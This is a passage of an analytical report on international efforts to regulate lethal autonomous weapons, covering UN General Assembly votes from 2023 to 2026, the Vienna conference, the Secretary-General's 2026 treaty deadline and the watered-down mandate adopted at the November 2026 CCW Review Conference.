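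The American commentary gives this criticism some support. Starting from principle (a), the United States proposed that the Group confirm that armies may lawfully use weapons that select and attack targets the operator did not specifically intend to strike. It gave the example of a system that shoots down incoming projectiles, and it attached conditions about reliability, precautions and civilian harm. The proposal may well be legally correct, but it shows that a government could use the principles to secure permission for autonomous weapons as easily as to restrict them.

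However, opponents of a treaty did not need the principles to make their case. The Group's 2018 report already records the view that existing law was enough. Russia and Turkey were still making similar arguments in 2026, and they relied on humanitarian law, which would apply even without principle (a). France and Germany still considered the matter open, since both signed the 2025 statement calling for negotiations. The principles may have delayed the talks somewhat in 2020 and 2021, but the pandemic and the Russian objection were disrupting them anyway.

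The case for the principles is that they established a shared language. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, list two of them among the Group's points of consensus: that humanitarian law applies, and that human responsibility cannot pass to a machine. According to the United Nations report for 2022, that year's mandate repeated part of the principles' opening sentence. The two consensus principles also appear in the second part of the rolling text, and later parts call for legal reviews and a responsible chain of command, as principles (e) and (d) do.

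Some of this overlap would exist without the principles. The Political Declaration also refers to a responsible human chain of command, in words close to principle (d). But the law of war required responsible command long before anyone discussed autonomous weapons, so the Declaration may not have taken the phrase from the principles.

Principle (c) is better evidence because it was new. For years, some states had asked for "meaningful human control" over every autonomous weapon, while others replied that the human role the law requires depends on the situation. In 2019, they all accepted that context matters in deciding how people and machines should interact. Robert in den Bosch later put the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" into the rolling text, and most states supported it in 2025. Bruun and colleagues trace the agreement about context back to principle (c). In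 den Bosch might have found the same compromise without it, but he did not have to persuade states again that context matters.

The record therefore supports the claim about shared language better than the claim that the principles gave opponents an excuse. But the effect was small. The 2021 session and the detailed draft of 2022 both failed despite the agreed wording. The definition, the two tiers and the limits on targets, area and duration are the parts of the rolling text that would matter most in a treaty, and they all came from other proposals.

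Principle (c) also left an ambiguity unresolved. Under it, human-machine interaction "should ensure" that armies use these weapons lawfully. This could mean that the law requires human control, or that human control is just a good way to comply. In 2025, Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued for the first reading and the United States for the second. A treaty would have to choose between them, because a government that accepts only the second can reduce human control whenever it believes a machine would comply just as well.

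## What did the General Assembly and the Vienna conference add?

The last of the guiding principles describes the CCW as an appropriate place to deal with autonomous weapons. Many governments that wanted a treaty came to doubt this, and from 2023 they also pursued the subject at the UN General Assembly. Austria, which led the effort, hosted an international conference in Vienna in April 2024. More states took part as a result, and it became clear which ones objected, but nobody opened negotiations on a treaty.

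### Why supporters of a treaty went to New York

The Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, built on a joint statement that seventy states had made in the First Committee a year earlier, according to Stop Killer Robots (2023). The resolution only requested a study. Klare (2023), in *UN to Address Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reported that the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt saw the study as a way to prepare the ground for regulation.

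The Assembly also includes states that have no say in Geneva, since about a third of its 193 members are not parties to the CCW. Egypt, which never ratified the convention, voted for the 2023 resolution and told the committee that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people. Iran, also not a party, complained in the same debate that the draft did not clearly define the weapons.

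States outside the CCW can attend its meetings as observers, but their access depends on the parties. Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024) describes how Russia blocked the rules of procedure at the annual meeting in November 2024. The delegates continued informally, and the livestream ended before they reached substantive issues. The chair of the Group of Governmental Experts then discussed the rolling text in a session for parties only. Such restrictions also affect campaigners, so the campaign had an interest in complaining. Still, the episode shows how a dispute over procedure can shut out states that are not parties.

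### What an Assembly resolution can do

Assembly resolutions express the opinion of the states that vote for them, but only Security Council resolutions are binding, as Computer Weekly (2023) noted when the committee approved the first text on autonomous weapons. The Assembly cannot order an army to stop using a weapon. It also has no authority over the CCW, whose parties set their own mandates, so it can only call on them to act.

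The General Assembly has more power over the UN itself. It can ask the Secretary-General for a report, put a subject on next year's agenda and convene meetings open to every member. It can also launch treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, but none of its resolutions on autonomous weapons did so.

Each resolution goes through two votes. The First Committee, where every member has a seat, votes on a draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly, or plenary, usually votes in December. The totals differ even when few governments change their minds, because some delegations miss one of the votes. In 2023, for example, 177 states voted in committee and 167 in the plenary on 22 December.

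### The votes from 2023 to 2026

The plenary totals below come from the UN's catalogue entries for the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and its 2024 and 2025 resolutions of the same name. The first of the three committee results is from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The other two are from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Votes are listed as for, against and abstaining.

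| Year | Committee | Plenary | Against in the plenary | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | A report by the Secretary-General on the views of states and others |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all UN members |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Completion of the Geneva elements "with a view to future negotiations" |

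In 2026, 163 states supported a fourth resolution in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is seven more than in the 2025 committee vote, but the committee figure is not comparable with the plenary total of 164.

Some states changed their votes even though the totals stayed steady. India voted against the resolution in 2023, as Jiji Press' *国連、「AI兵器」で初の総会決議 議論加速へ、152カ国賛成* (2023) reported, and abstained in 2024. Ukraine, Romania and the three Baltic states also abstained in 2024, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2025, none of these six states opposed the resolution or abstained. China abstained all three times.

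States can also ask for separate votes on individual paragraphs, and these often reveal more than the overall result. In 2023, five states opposed the resolution as a whole, but none voted against the paragraph requesting a report, which would gather opinions without committing anyone to anything. In the 2025 plenary, the paragraph mentioning future negotiations was the most contested, with 138 votes for, five against and 14 abstentions. Four states opposed even putting the subject on the next year's agenda.

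### Why the American vote changed

The United States voted for the 2023 resolution. Its delegate told the committee that the views of all UN members should be taken into account, but that the United States did not support "the creation of a parallel process" that would undermine the Group in Geneva. The United States neither opposed the 2024 resolution nor abstained. In 2025, it voted against the resolution, as did Israel, which had abstained in both earlier plenary votes.

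The text does not easily explain this change. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) welcomes the Group's "ongoing and valuable work", leaves the drafting to the Geneva talks and orders no further meetings in New York. On a parallel process, the 2025 resolution was closer to the American position of 2023 than the 2024 resolution had been. The United States may have disliked the reference to future negotiations, or the paragraph noting the Secretary-General's calls for a binding treaty.

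A broader change of policy is the more likely explanation. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and that autumn the United States also opposed two other resolutions on military AI, which went well beyond the Geneva group's work. One concerned AI in the military domain generally, and the other demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025) lists only five opponents of the first and nine of the second, including Russia both times. France and the United Kingdom also voted against the nuclear text, but neither opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons.

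### The Secretary-General's report and the New York consultations

The report that states requested in 2023 came out in August 2024. It drew on 58 submissions, some of them joint, from more than 73 countries and 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The Assembly had asked for the full range of views, with the submissions in an annex, so the report could record them without reconciling them. Secretary-General António Guterres also repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026.

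More than 73 countries responded to the voluntary request, a respectable number but well under half of the UN's membership. Governments with strong opinions were presumably more likely to respond. The report is therefore better evidence of what states argued than of how many supported each position.

The Assembly next asked for consultations, which took place in New York in May 2025. All UN members and observers could take part, even if they had not joined the CCW. Supporters hoped for a wider discussion than the one in Geneva, which centres on humanitarian law. Stop Killer Robots wanted more attention to human rights and to the ethics of weapons that target people. The 2024 resolution had encouraged this by affirming that human rights law and international criminal law apply to autonomous weapons, as the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military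 Domain* records.

Delegations from 96 states attended the consultations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). That is about half of the UN's members and slightly more than the 88 states at the Geneva session of August 2018. The consultations were informal, so states could speak but could not adopt rules or set a mandate.

The 2025 resolution noted the consultations "with appreciation" and encouraged "further exchanges" but did not arrange any. It also left international criminal law out of its list of applicable law. Stop Killer Robots called the result extremely disappointing and thought the sponsors wanted to show support for the Group, whose mandate had a year left.

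The sponsors could probably have won a vote for more talks. On the same day, the Assembly voted 167 to five to hold informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva, even though the United States and Russia voted against it. A similar proposal on autonomous weapons would have passed comfortably with even two-thirds of the support for the 2025 resolution.

Majority voting removed the veto, but states still bargained over the text because the sponsors evidently wanted more than a bare majority. A resolution has less influence on the main military powers if they oppose it, so sponsors have a reason to soften it even when they don't need those powers' votes. Stop Killer Robots complained that a few militarised states had used this bargaining to greatly reduce the ambition of the 2024 text.

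### Vienna and the regional conferences

Austria held its conference, "Humanity at the Crossroads", on 29 and 30 April 2024, while the Secretary-General was preparing his report. The Austrian foreign ministry invited governments, international organisations, campaigners, researchers and companies, and people from well over 100 countries came. Because the conference was not part of the CCW or the Assembly, Austria could set the agenda without other states' agreement.

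The foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, told the participants that this was "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation". The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later argued for international control of atomic energy. Schallenberg meant that governments should agree on limits before the weapons spread.

The analogy to the atomic bomb conveys the urgency better than it describes the technology. Building a bomb took rare materials and an enormous state project, and inspectors can look for both. A remote-controlled drone may need only new software to become an autonomous weapon. The case for acting early may therefore be stronger than it was for the bomb, but compliance would be harder to check.

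The conference ended with a summary by the Austrian chair that called for urgent work towards an international legal instrument. A chair's summary has no legal force, and it carries less political weight than the guiding principles because the chair alone is responsible for the text and participants do not negotiate it. A government's attendance does not show that it agreed with the summary.

Such a conference can still prepare the way for a treaty. Austria hosted one on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2014, and the treaty banning those weapons followed less than three years later. The nuclear-armed states stayed out of that treaty, which helps explain why a military power might be wary of a similar meeting on autonomous weapons. However, the Assembly resolutions that followed the autonomous weapons conference did not call for negotiations outside the CCW.

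Regional meetings had already built support in countries that rarely lead disarmament talks. Costa Rica hosted Latin American and Caribbean states in February 2023, and more than 30 of them called for a binding treaty. Caribbean governments issued their own declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September. The Philippines held a meeting for the Indo-Pacific in December, and Sierra Leone held one for West Africa in April 2024. All four host countries were among the 30 states that joined Austria in sponsoring the 2025 resolution.

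States disagreed about these meetings themselves. The 2023 resolution acknowledged the contribution of "international and regional conferences and initiatives", and Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Mali voted against that line. Iran objected to mentioning an event that had deliberately excluded some UN members. Like-minded states can agree quickly at a meeting partly because its hosts choose whom to invite, but the states they leave out have little reason to respect the result.

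### Did a second track help or hurt?

Russia argued in 2023 that the Assembly's involvement would undermine the Group and fragment the discussion. It called the Group the only ideal forum because it included the states most active in research and balanced humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence needs. The United States voted for the resolution but shared the worry about a parallel process. Small delegations also have few experts to send to two sets of talks, and a government that dislikes a proposal in one forum can ask to wait for the other.

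Part of Russia's argument is hard to take at face value, since the same statement opposed any binding instrument and any moratorium on these weapons. For a government with that aim, the great advantage of Geneva is that it can block agreement there. But the point about membership is sound, because a text that the leading military powers helped to write is more likely to affect what they do.

Supporters of the second track could reply that it never competed with the first. Each resolution endorsed the Group's work, and the Assembly gave a voice to states outside the CCW. The Geneva talks also became more productive after the Assembly took up the subject. The First Committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023, and later that month the CCW parties gave the Group the mandate that led to the rolling text.

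This timing counts against the claim that a second track would damage the first, as there is little sign that the General Assembly's resolutions made the Group lose members or momentum. It does not prove that pressure from the Assembly caused the progress. The CCW parties set the Group's work at their annual meetings anyway, and the chair's drafting may have mattered more.

The clearest gain was that objections became public. The General Assembly records each government's vote, whereas in Geneva a few governments can weaken a report in closed consultations, and outsiders often have to rely on diplomats' accounts of who did it. No more than six states voted against any of the first three resolutions in the plenary, which makes it harder for a government to argue that the world is too divided to regulate autonomous weapons.

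Supporters of a treaty can also overstate the General Assembly votes. The 2025 resolution only asked the CCW parties to finish their elements and look towards negotiations, so a vote for it was not a vote for a treaty. It received 164 votes, but three months earlier only 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate. Some of the difference comes from states outside the CCW, but many CCW parties were also willing to encourage the Geneva talks without committing to negotiations.

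The Assembly had left the decision to the Geneva talks, and it could not change the outcome when the Review Conference of November 2026 did not commit to a binding treaty.

On 30 November 2026, the foreign affairs committee of Austria's parliament unanimously asked the foreign minister to keep pressing, especially through the UN, for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that lack human control over targeting and the use of force. APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026) reports that the committee also wanted a common position among EU states, one of which, Poland, had abstained in the 2025 vote. The opposition Greens also proposed a national ban, arguing that Austria needed one to be credible abroad. The governing parties left it out of their own motion because they were concerned about Austria acting alone.

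## What became of the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline?

In 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres set states a deadline of 2026 to finish a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The CCW parties' last chance to act on it was the Review Conference of November 2026. They ended the conference without a treaty or a mandate to negotiate one, and gave themselves until 2028 to write a document that may not be binding.

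### What Guterres asked for

Guterres set the 2026 deadline in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief published in July 2023. He recommended a binding instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and to regulate all others. That October, he and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, jointly urged governments to start negotiations and conclude them by 2026.

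Some reports from 2026 describe an easier target. The Associated Press wrote in November that the deadline was for "launching negotiations", although the same article mentions Guterres's hopes for a binding deal that year. In March, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had correctly described it as a deadline for agreeing a binding instrument. States met neither deadline. If the November conference had adopted a mandate to negotiate, that would have met a deadline for launching talks but not the one that Guterres and Spoljaric set.

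The looser version may have spread because Guterres's own requests had become more modest. When he and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026, they warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting people autonomously, according to the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). They called the November conference the "clearest path available" towards binding rules and said that the year had to be a turning point. The conference met with six weeks of the year left, too late to realistically ask states to finish a binding instrument. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres urged them in a video message to move towards negotiating one.

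### Why the date was out of reach

The CCW parties set their own timetable in November 2023, a month after the joint appeal. They encouraged the Group of Governmental Experts to finish its elements before the end of 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. This schedule left no time to negotiate a treaty by the 2026 deadline. Even if the Group finished early, its report would go to a Review Conference that did not meet until November 2026.

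To meet the deadline, the parties would have had to strengthen the mandate at one of the annual meetings in between. Russia's procedural objections dominated the 2024 meeting. The parties had agreed beforehand to shorten the 2025 meeting, which lasted 31 minutes. A later issue of Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recounts that delegations skipped the general debate, adopted a report and set the dates for 2026.

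By March 2026, Robert in den Bosch, the Group's chair, was openly predicting that states would miss the deadline. He told Le Poidevin that the deadline lay outside the remit of the Geneva talks, where governments were struggling to agree even on non-binding elements. However, he did not think they could wait, because technology would overtake them. When he opened the Group's final session, he told delegates that they were there to formulate elements of an instrument, "nothing less, but also nothing more" (United Nations, 2026).

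### The proposals for November

Delegates at the Review Conference had to decide whether to launch negotiations and whether the result should be binding, as Edwards (2026) explained on the opening day in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Nobody expected the conference to produce a treaty in a week.

The most ambitious plan came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes their proposed mandate for 25 days of negotiations over three sessions in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty, and his newsletter followed the conference closely. The seven states wanted negotiators to start from the elements that the Group had adopted in September, and did not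 list any prohibitions themselves.

Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, circulated a slower plan on 23 October. He proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Like the seven-state plan, his would have produced a draft protocol, but a year later and with only five more days of negotiations.

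Six days later, the General Assembly's First Committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. The wording was stronger than the previous year's "with a view to future negotiations", but it did not specify a protocol either.

On the first day of the conference, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, replied that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months (Guardian, cited in Bot Mutiny, *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva*, 2026). Her figure is a fair guide to how fast willing governments can draft a treaty,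 but her two treaties are weaker evidence of how long it takes to persuade an opponent with a veto, because no opponent had one in those negotiations.

Reports differ on what the large European countries wanted. The Guardian reported that Britain, France and Germany resisted a new law and wanted a non-binding agreement. Politico, as summarized by Stanciuc, also reported that Britain opposed binding rules, along with Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. But it said France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

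Politico's version is more specific and fits better with the rest of the record. France and Germany had both declared themselves ready to negotiate in 2025, and a text much like the French idea appeared in the conference room on the last night. Neither country was asking for a purely voluntary agreement or insisting on a protocol. The European Union, whose members included three of the seven sponsors, asked for an "ambitious negotiating mandate" and left the legal form open.

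By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Guardian listed China among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, although China had abstained on all three of the earlier Assembly resolutions.

### The last night

Russia objected to the agenda at the start of the conference, and the talks had to continue informally. A clear majority still backed Schialer's plan early in the week, and about a dozen states supported the faster one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, however, the plan's main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on.

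*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the wording at each later stage. Løvold wanted a treaty, and because the meetings were closed, some of the detail relies on what delegates chose to tell him. The overall direction matches news agency reports.

| Time | What the Group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
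| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | First a protocol, then a partly binding instrument presumed to be a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
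| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

The "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework treaty. The Friday text would mostly have specified and codified existing law, adding new rules only "where appropriate". A draft that Reuters saw that day called for states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

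The conference was supposed to close at 6 p.m. on Friday. Diplomats disagreed even about how the talks were going. One saw positions converging, while another called them "very, very entrenched".

The supporters of a treaty made most of the concessions during the night. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they were afraid of leaving with nothing. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, had already argued in public that delegates could not leave "with empty hands".

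By 2:00 a.m. on 21 November, the text no longer said that the instrument would be binding, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both phrases were gone by 3:30, and negotiators announced the deal at about 4:30.

Accounts differ on how much responsibility the United States shared for this. Løvold describes the two governments as weakening the text together. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the American delegates were seeking a statement everyone could accept. These accounts are compatible, since a government can negotiate in good faith towards a weak text. The United States had asked for voluntary guidelines from the start and had no need to obstruct a meeting already moving in that direction.

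### What states adopted

Under the new mandate, the Group of Governmental Experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, to fall under international humanitarian law. The Group will report back in 2028. It will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The parties will choose between the two only after the drafting is finished.

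Under the previous mandate, the Group was to produce only "a set of elements", without prejudging the question of legal form. The new mandate allows the Group to write a complete document and raises the question of its legal form. But the parties could choose a voluntary framework and still fulfil the mandate.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the hours spent on it suggest. In 2019, at Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, whose work led to a binding treaty in 2024. But the Assembly had specified a convention in advance. In Geneva, losing the word "protocol" was a bigger concession than losing "negotiate", because nothing in the new mandate now points towards a binding result.

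Reports conflict on whether the conference completed its other business, reviewing the whole convention and adopting a final declaration. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reported that states had adopted a declaration on 20 November. The article appeared that afternoon, about twelve hours before the conference ended, and relied on a draft of the final report. The draft is not evidence of what delegates later did, because officials usually write such drafts in the past tense so that delegates can adopt them unchanged.

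Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave Deen a very different account. He said the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure, and that a week of informal meetings had deprived it of its mandate to review the convention. Jurist reported after the event that delegates had approved a draft final document containing the new mandate, but its report did not mention a declaration. Most likely, states adopted the mandate but did not carry out a proper review. It is unconfirmed whether the approved document also included a declaration.

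### "Significant achievement" or "watered-down mandate"?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she accepted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry was more positive, describing a "significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a press release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). A Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, had chaired the conference, so the ministry was partly assessing its own work.

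Stop Killer Robots called the same decision a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said it put off the problem for two more years. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

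The two sides were mostly comparing the outcome with different things. It is better than the 2023 mandate, since the Group now has a complete document to write and a date for finishing it. It is much worse than Schialer's plan, which was already a compromise and had majority support a few days earlier. Compared with what Guterres had asked for, it is a clear failure. If the Group agrees on a protocol in 2028, the parties adopt it that year and ratification takes as long as it did for Protocol V, the first binding rules will take effect in about 2031.

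Still, Løvold goes a little too far in concluding that Russia and the United States "got what they had sought". In October, he had predicted that they would push for voluntary measures, a consensus rule that gave each of them a veto, and an extension without a firm end date. They got the consensus rule, but the choice between voluntary and binding measures is still open, and the mandate does have an end date, three years earlier than under the five-year American proposal. Treaty supporters gave up a great deal that night, but they kept the timetable from Schialer's plan.

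### What the deadline did

The joint appeal may have encouraged some governments to act. According to Løvold, Richard Lennane, an adviser at the ICRC, said in October 2026 that states were responding to it by preparing draft mandates for a binding instrument. The ICRC co-wrote the appeal, so he could be expected to credit it. But the 2026 deadline did give campaigners, the Pope and sympathetic governments something specific to ask for, and reporters kept mentioning it throughout the year.

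The deadline's influence is hard to separate from that of the CCW's own calendar. The Group's mandate ended in 2026 and the Review Conference had to decide what came next, so governments would have been writing proposals that autumn anyway. Either the deadline or the calendar could also explain the growth in support during the year. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week of March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. That was the first session of the Group's last year, so a government that wanted to influence the Review Conference had good reason to declare its position then, whatever date Guterres had chosen.

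The evidence of the deadline's limits is stronger. Guterres could publish reports, make appeals and send a video message, but only the CCW parties could put a draft protocol to the conference or adopt it. He could not penalize governments that ignored him. He was also due to leave office at the end of 2026, so governments that opposed a treaty knew that the deadline would pass just as his term ended.

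The deadline may also have weakened the side that wanted a treaty. Under a consensus rule, time pressure falls mainly on whoever needs an agreement. Russia could have left on Saturday morning without a decision and lost very little. Brazil and Austria would have seen the Group's mandate end with nothing to replace it, in the year that Guterres had said would bring a treaty. Most of this pressure came from the conference's closing time and the expiring mandate, and would have existed without his appeal. But by making 2026 the year of decision, he and the campaigners had made it more embarrassing to leave with nothing, especially for the governments that had supported them.

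The deadline for the landmine treaty worked differently. In October 1996 the Canadian government invited states to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban, and it was prepared to go ahead without the United States, Russia and China. Governments that disliked the ban could stay out, but they could not delay the signing.

The 2028 date falls between these two cases. The CCW parties set it themselves, so it binds the Group, which Guterres's appeal could not do. However, the deadline is for a report, and the Group could meet it by reporting that its members had failed to agree. Any party can still refuse to agree to the instrument, its legal form or another extension.

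## Did the consensus rule or the holdout states stop a treaty?

The consensus rule stopped a willing majority from starting treaty negotiations inside the CCW. But the rule alone does not explain the failure, because the parties banned blinding lasers under the same rule in 1995. Several states that build autonomous weapons did not want binding limits on them, and no voting rule could have made those states join a treaty.

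Commentators in November 2026 tended to stress one cause or the other. Max Tegmark blamed the rule, saying in a statement that Løvold quotes that "the consensus principle of the CCW has led to an empty agreement". The Associated Press pointed to states' interests, reporting that Russia and the United States wanted more freedom to develop the weapons. For anyone choosing a forum, moving to a body that votes would solve most of the problem if the rule was the main obstacle, but if the states were the obstacle, it would produce a treaty without the states whose membership matters most.

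### What the main military powers want

Russia objects to new rules on principle. In November 2024, its delegate told the First Committee that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and "does not need to be modernized or adapted". The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) also makes the military argument that these weapons can outperform human operators and make fewer errors. The delegate opposed "artificial prohibitions" on the weapons and "artificial deadlines" for the talks.

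Two months before the Review Conference, Russia told the preparatory committee that under any new mandate the Group of Governmental Experts should remain "a forum for discussions" (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, second-day transcript). Its refusal to accept the word "negotiate" in November was therefore predictable. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported that Russia also opposed binding measures at separate UN talks on military AI in 2026. Those talks were informal and had no treaty to adopt, so Russia's opposition did not depend on having a veto.

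The United States also relies on existing law, but its position has moved more, from supporting the General Assembly's first resolution to opposing the latest two. It largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). American diplomats still want the talks to continue. In September 2026, they called the CCW "the best and most credible forum" and said a successful Review Conference would adopt a new mandate building on the Group's report. Both statements are in the United Nations' transcript of the committee's first day, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026).

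Israel's position is close to the American one. Its mission in Geneva said it supported multilateral discussions, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, but it opposed binding rules in November 2026. In the Assembly, Israel has gone from abstaining to voting no.

India has argued that a treaty would be premature and that the subject belongs in the CCW. Fortune (2021) named it among that year's opponents of negotiations, along with the United States, Russia, Britain and Israel. India has since softened its position, and by 2025 it no longer opposed the Assembly's resolution or abstained on it.

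The United Kingdom has said for years that existing law is enough. In September 2026, its delegate asked for "a way forward that can command broad support" and would preserve the consensus behind the Group's report. A mandate that preserves consensus has to satisfy Russia, so a government with doubts about a treaty can sound neutral by asking for consensus and leave other states to object.

France and Germany have moved towards new rules without settling on their legal form. They began by promoting a political declaration, and in 2025 they said they were ready to negotiate. On 22 October 2026, they joined about fifty states in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, though the United Kingdom did not. A few weeks later, according to Politico, neither France nor Germany was insisting on a protocol. These positions are compatible, since a government can want serious negotiations without committing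 in advance to a binding result.

China supports a ban on autonomous weapons but defines them narrowly. Its 2018 position paper listed five features of an autonomous weapon: it is lethal, works without any human intervention throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to do things people did not expect. A ban on weapons with all five would not cover a drone that hunts tanks but has an off switch. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so China could support such a ban and give up almost nothing.

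In September 2026, China welcomed the Group's report, which uses a much broader definition, and said it favoured new rules for emerging technologies. It also wanted the next mandate to come from "consensus-based negotiations". The Guardian counted both China and Ukraine among the states that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

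Ukraine had abstained on the Assembly's 2024 resolution. Its later openness to a protocol suggests that a country fighting with drones won't necessarily oppose rules on them. But Ukraine could be confident that Russia would block a protocol, so it risked little by supporting one.

The states that wanted a treaty lowered their demands too. In 2021, Austria and New Zealand were calling for a total ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. By 2026, both were sponsoring a protocol based on the Group's elements, which would let armies use many autonomous weapons under certain conditions.

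A government that believes existing law is enough can still accept a treaty that writes that law down, which the "framework protocol" proposed on the Friday of the Review Conference would mostly have done. The United States, Israel, India and the United Kingdom have all doubted the need for a treaty, but only Russia held up the meetings and, by Løvold's account, refused negotiations of any kind.

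### Why block a treaty that you can stay out of?

No state has to join a CCW protocol, so Russia and the United States could have let the others adopt one. Their resistance makes more sense if a protocol would affect even states that don't join it.

One likely reason is that a treaty can change how people read the law that already binds everyone. If a hundred states adopted a protocol stating that humanitarian law requires human control over every autonomous weapon, courts, allies and campaigners could cite it as evidence of what the law had always required, even against a state outside the protocol. The American delegate evidently had this in mind on 3 September 2026, when he told the Group that the report had to state existing legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not one, according to a United Nations transcript.

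A treaty's effect on allies and customers is another likely reason. If Germany and Japan accepted limits on autonomous weapons, American forces would have to take those limits into account in joint operations, and American companies would have fewer buyers. The United States never joined the 1997 landmine ban, but for some years it kept its policy close to the ban, partly because most of its allies were members.

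Russia expressed a more general worry in September 2026, when it complained that some countries and campaigners were using humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to justify prohibitions on particular weapons. A government that sees each new protocol as a precedent for the next has a reason to block even a protocol it would never have to comply with.

### How one state can hold up a meeting

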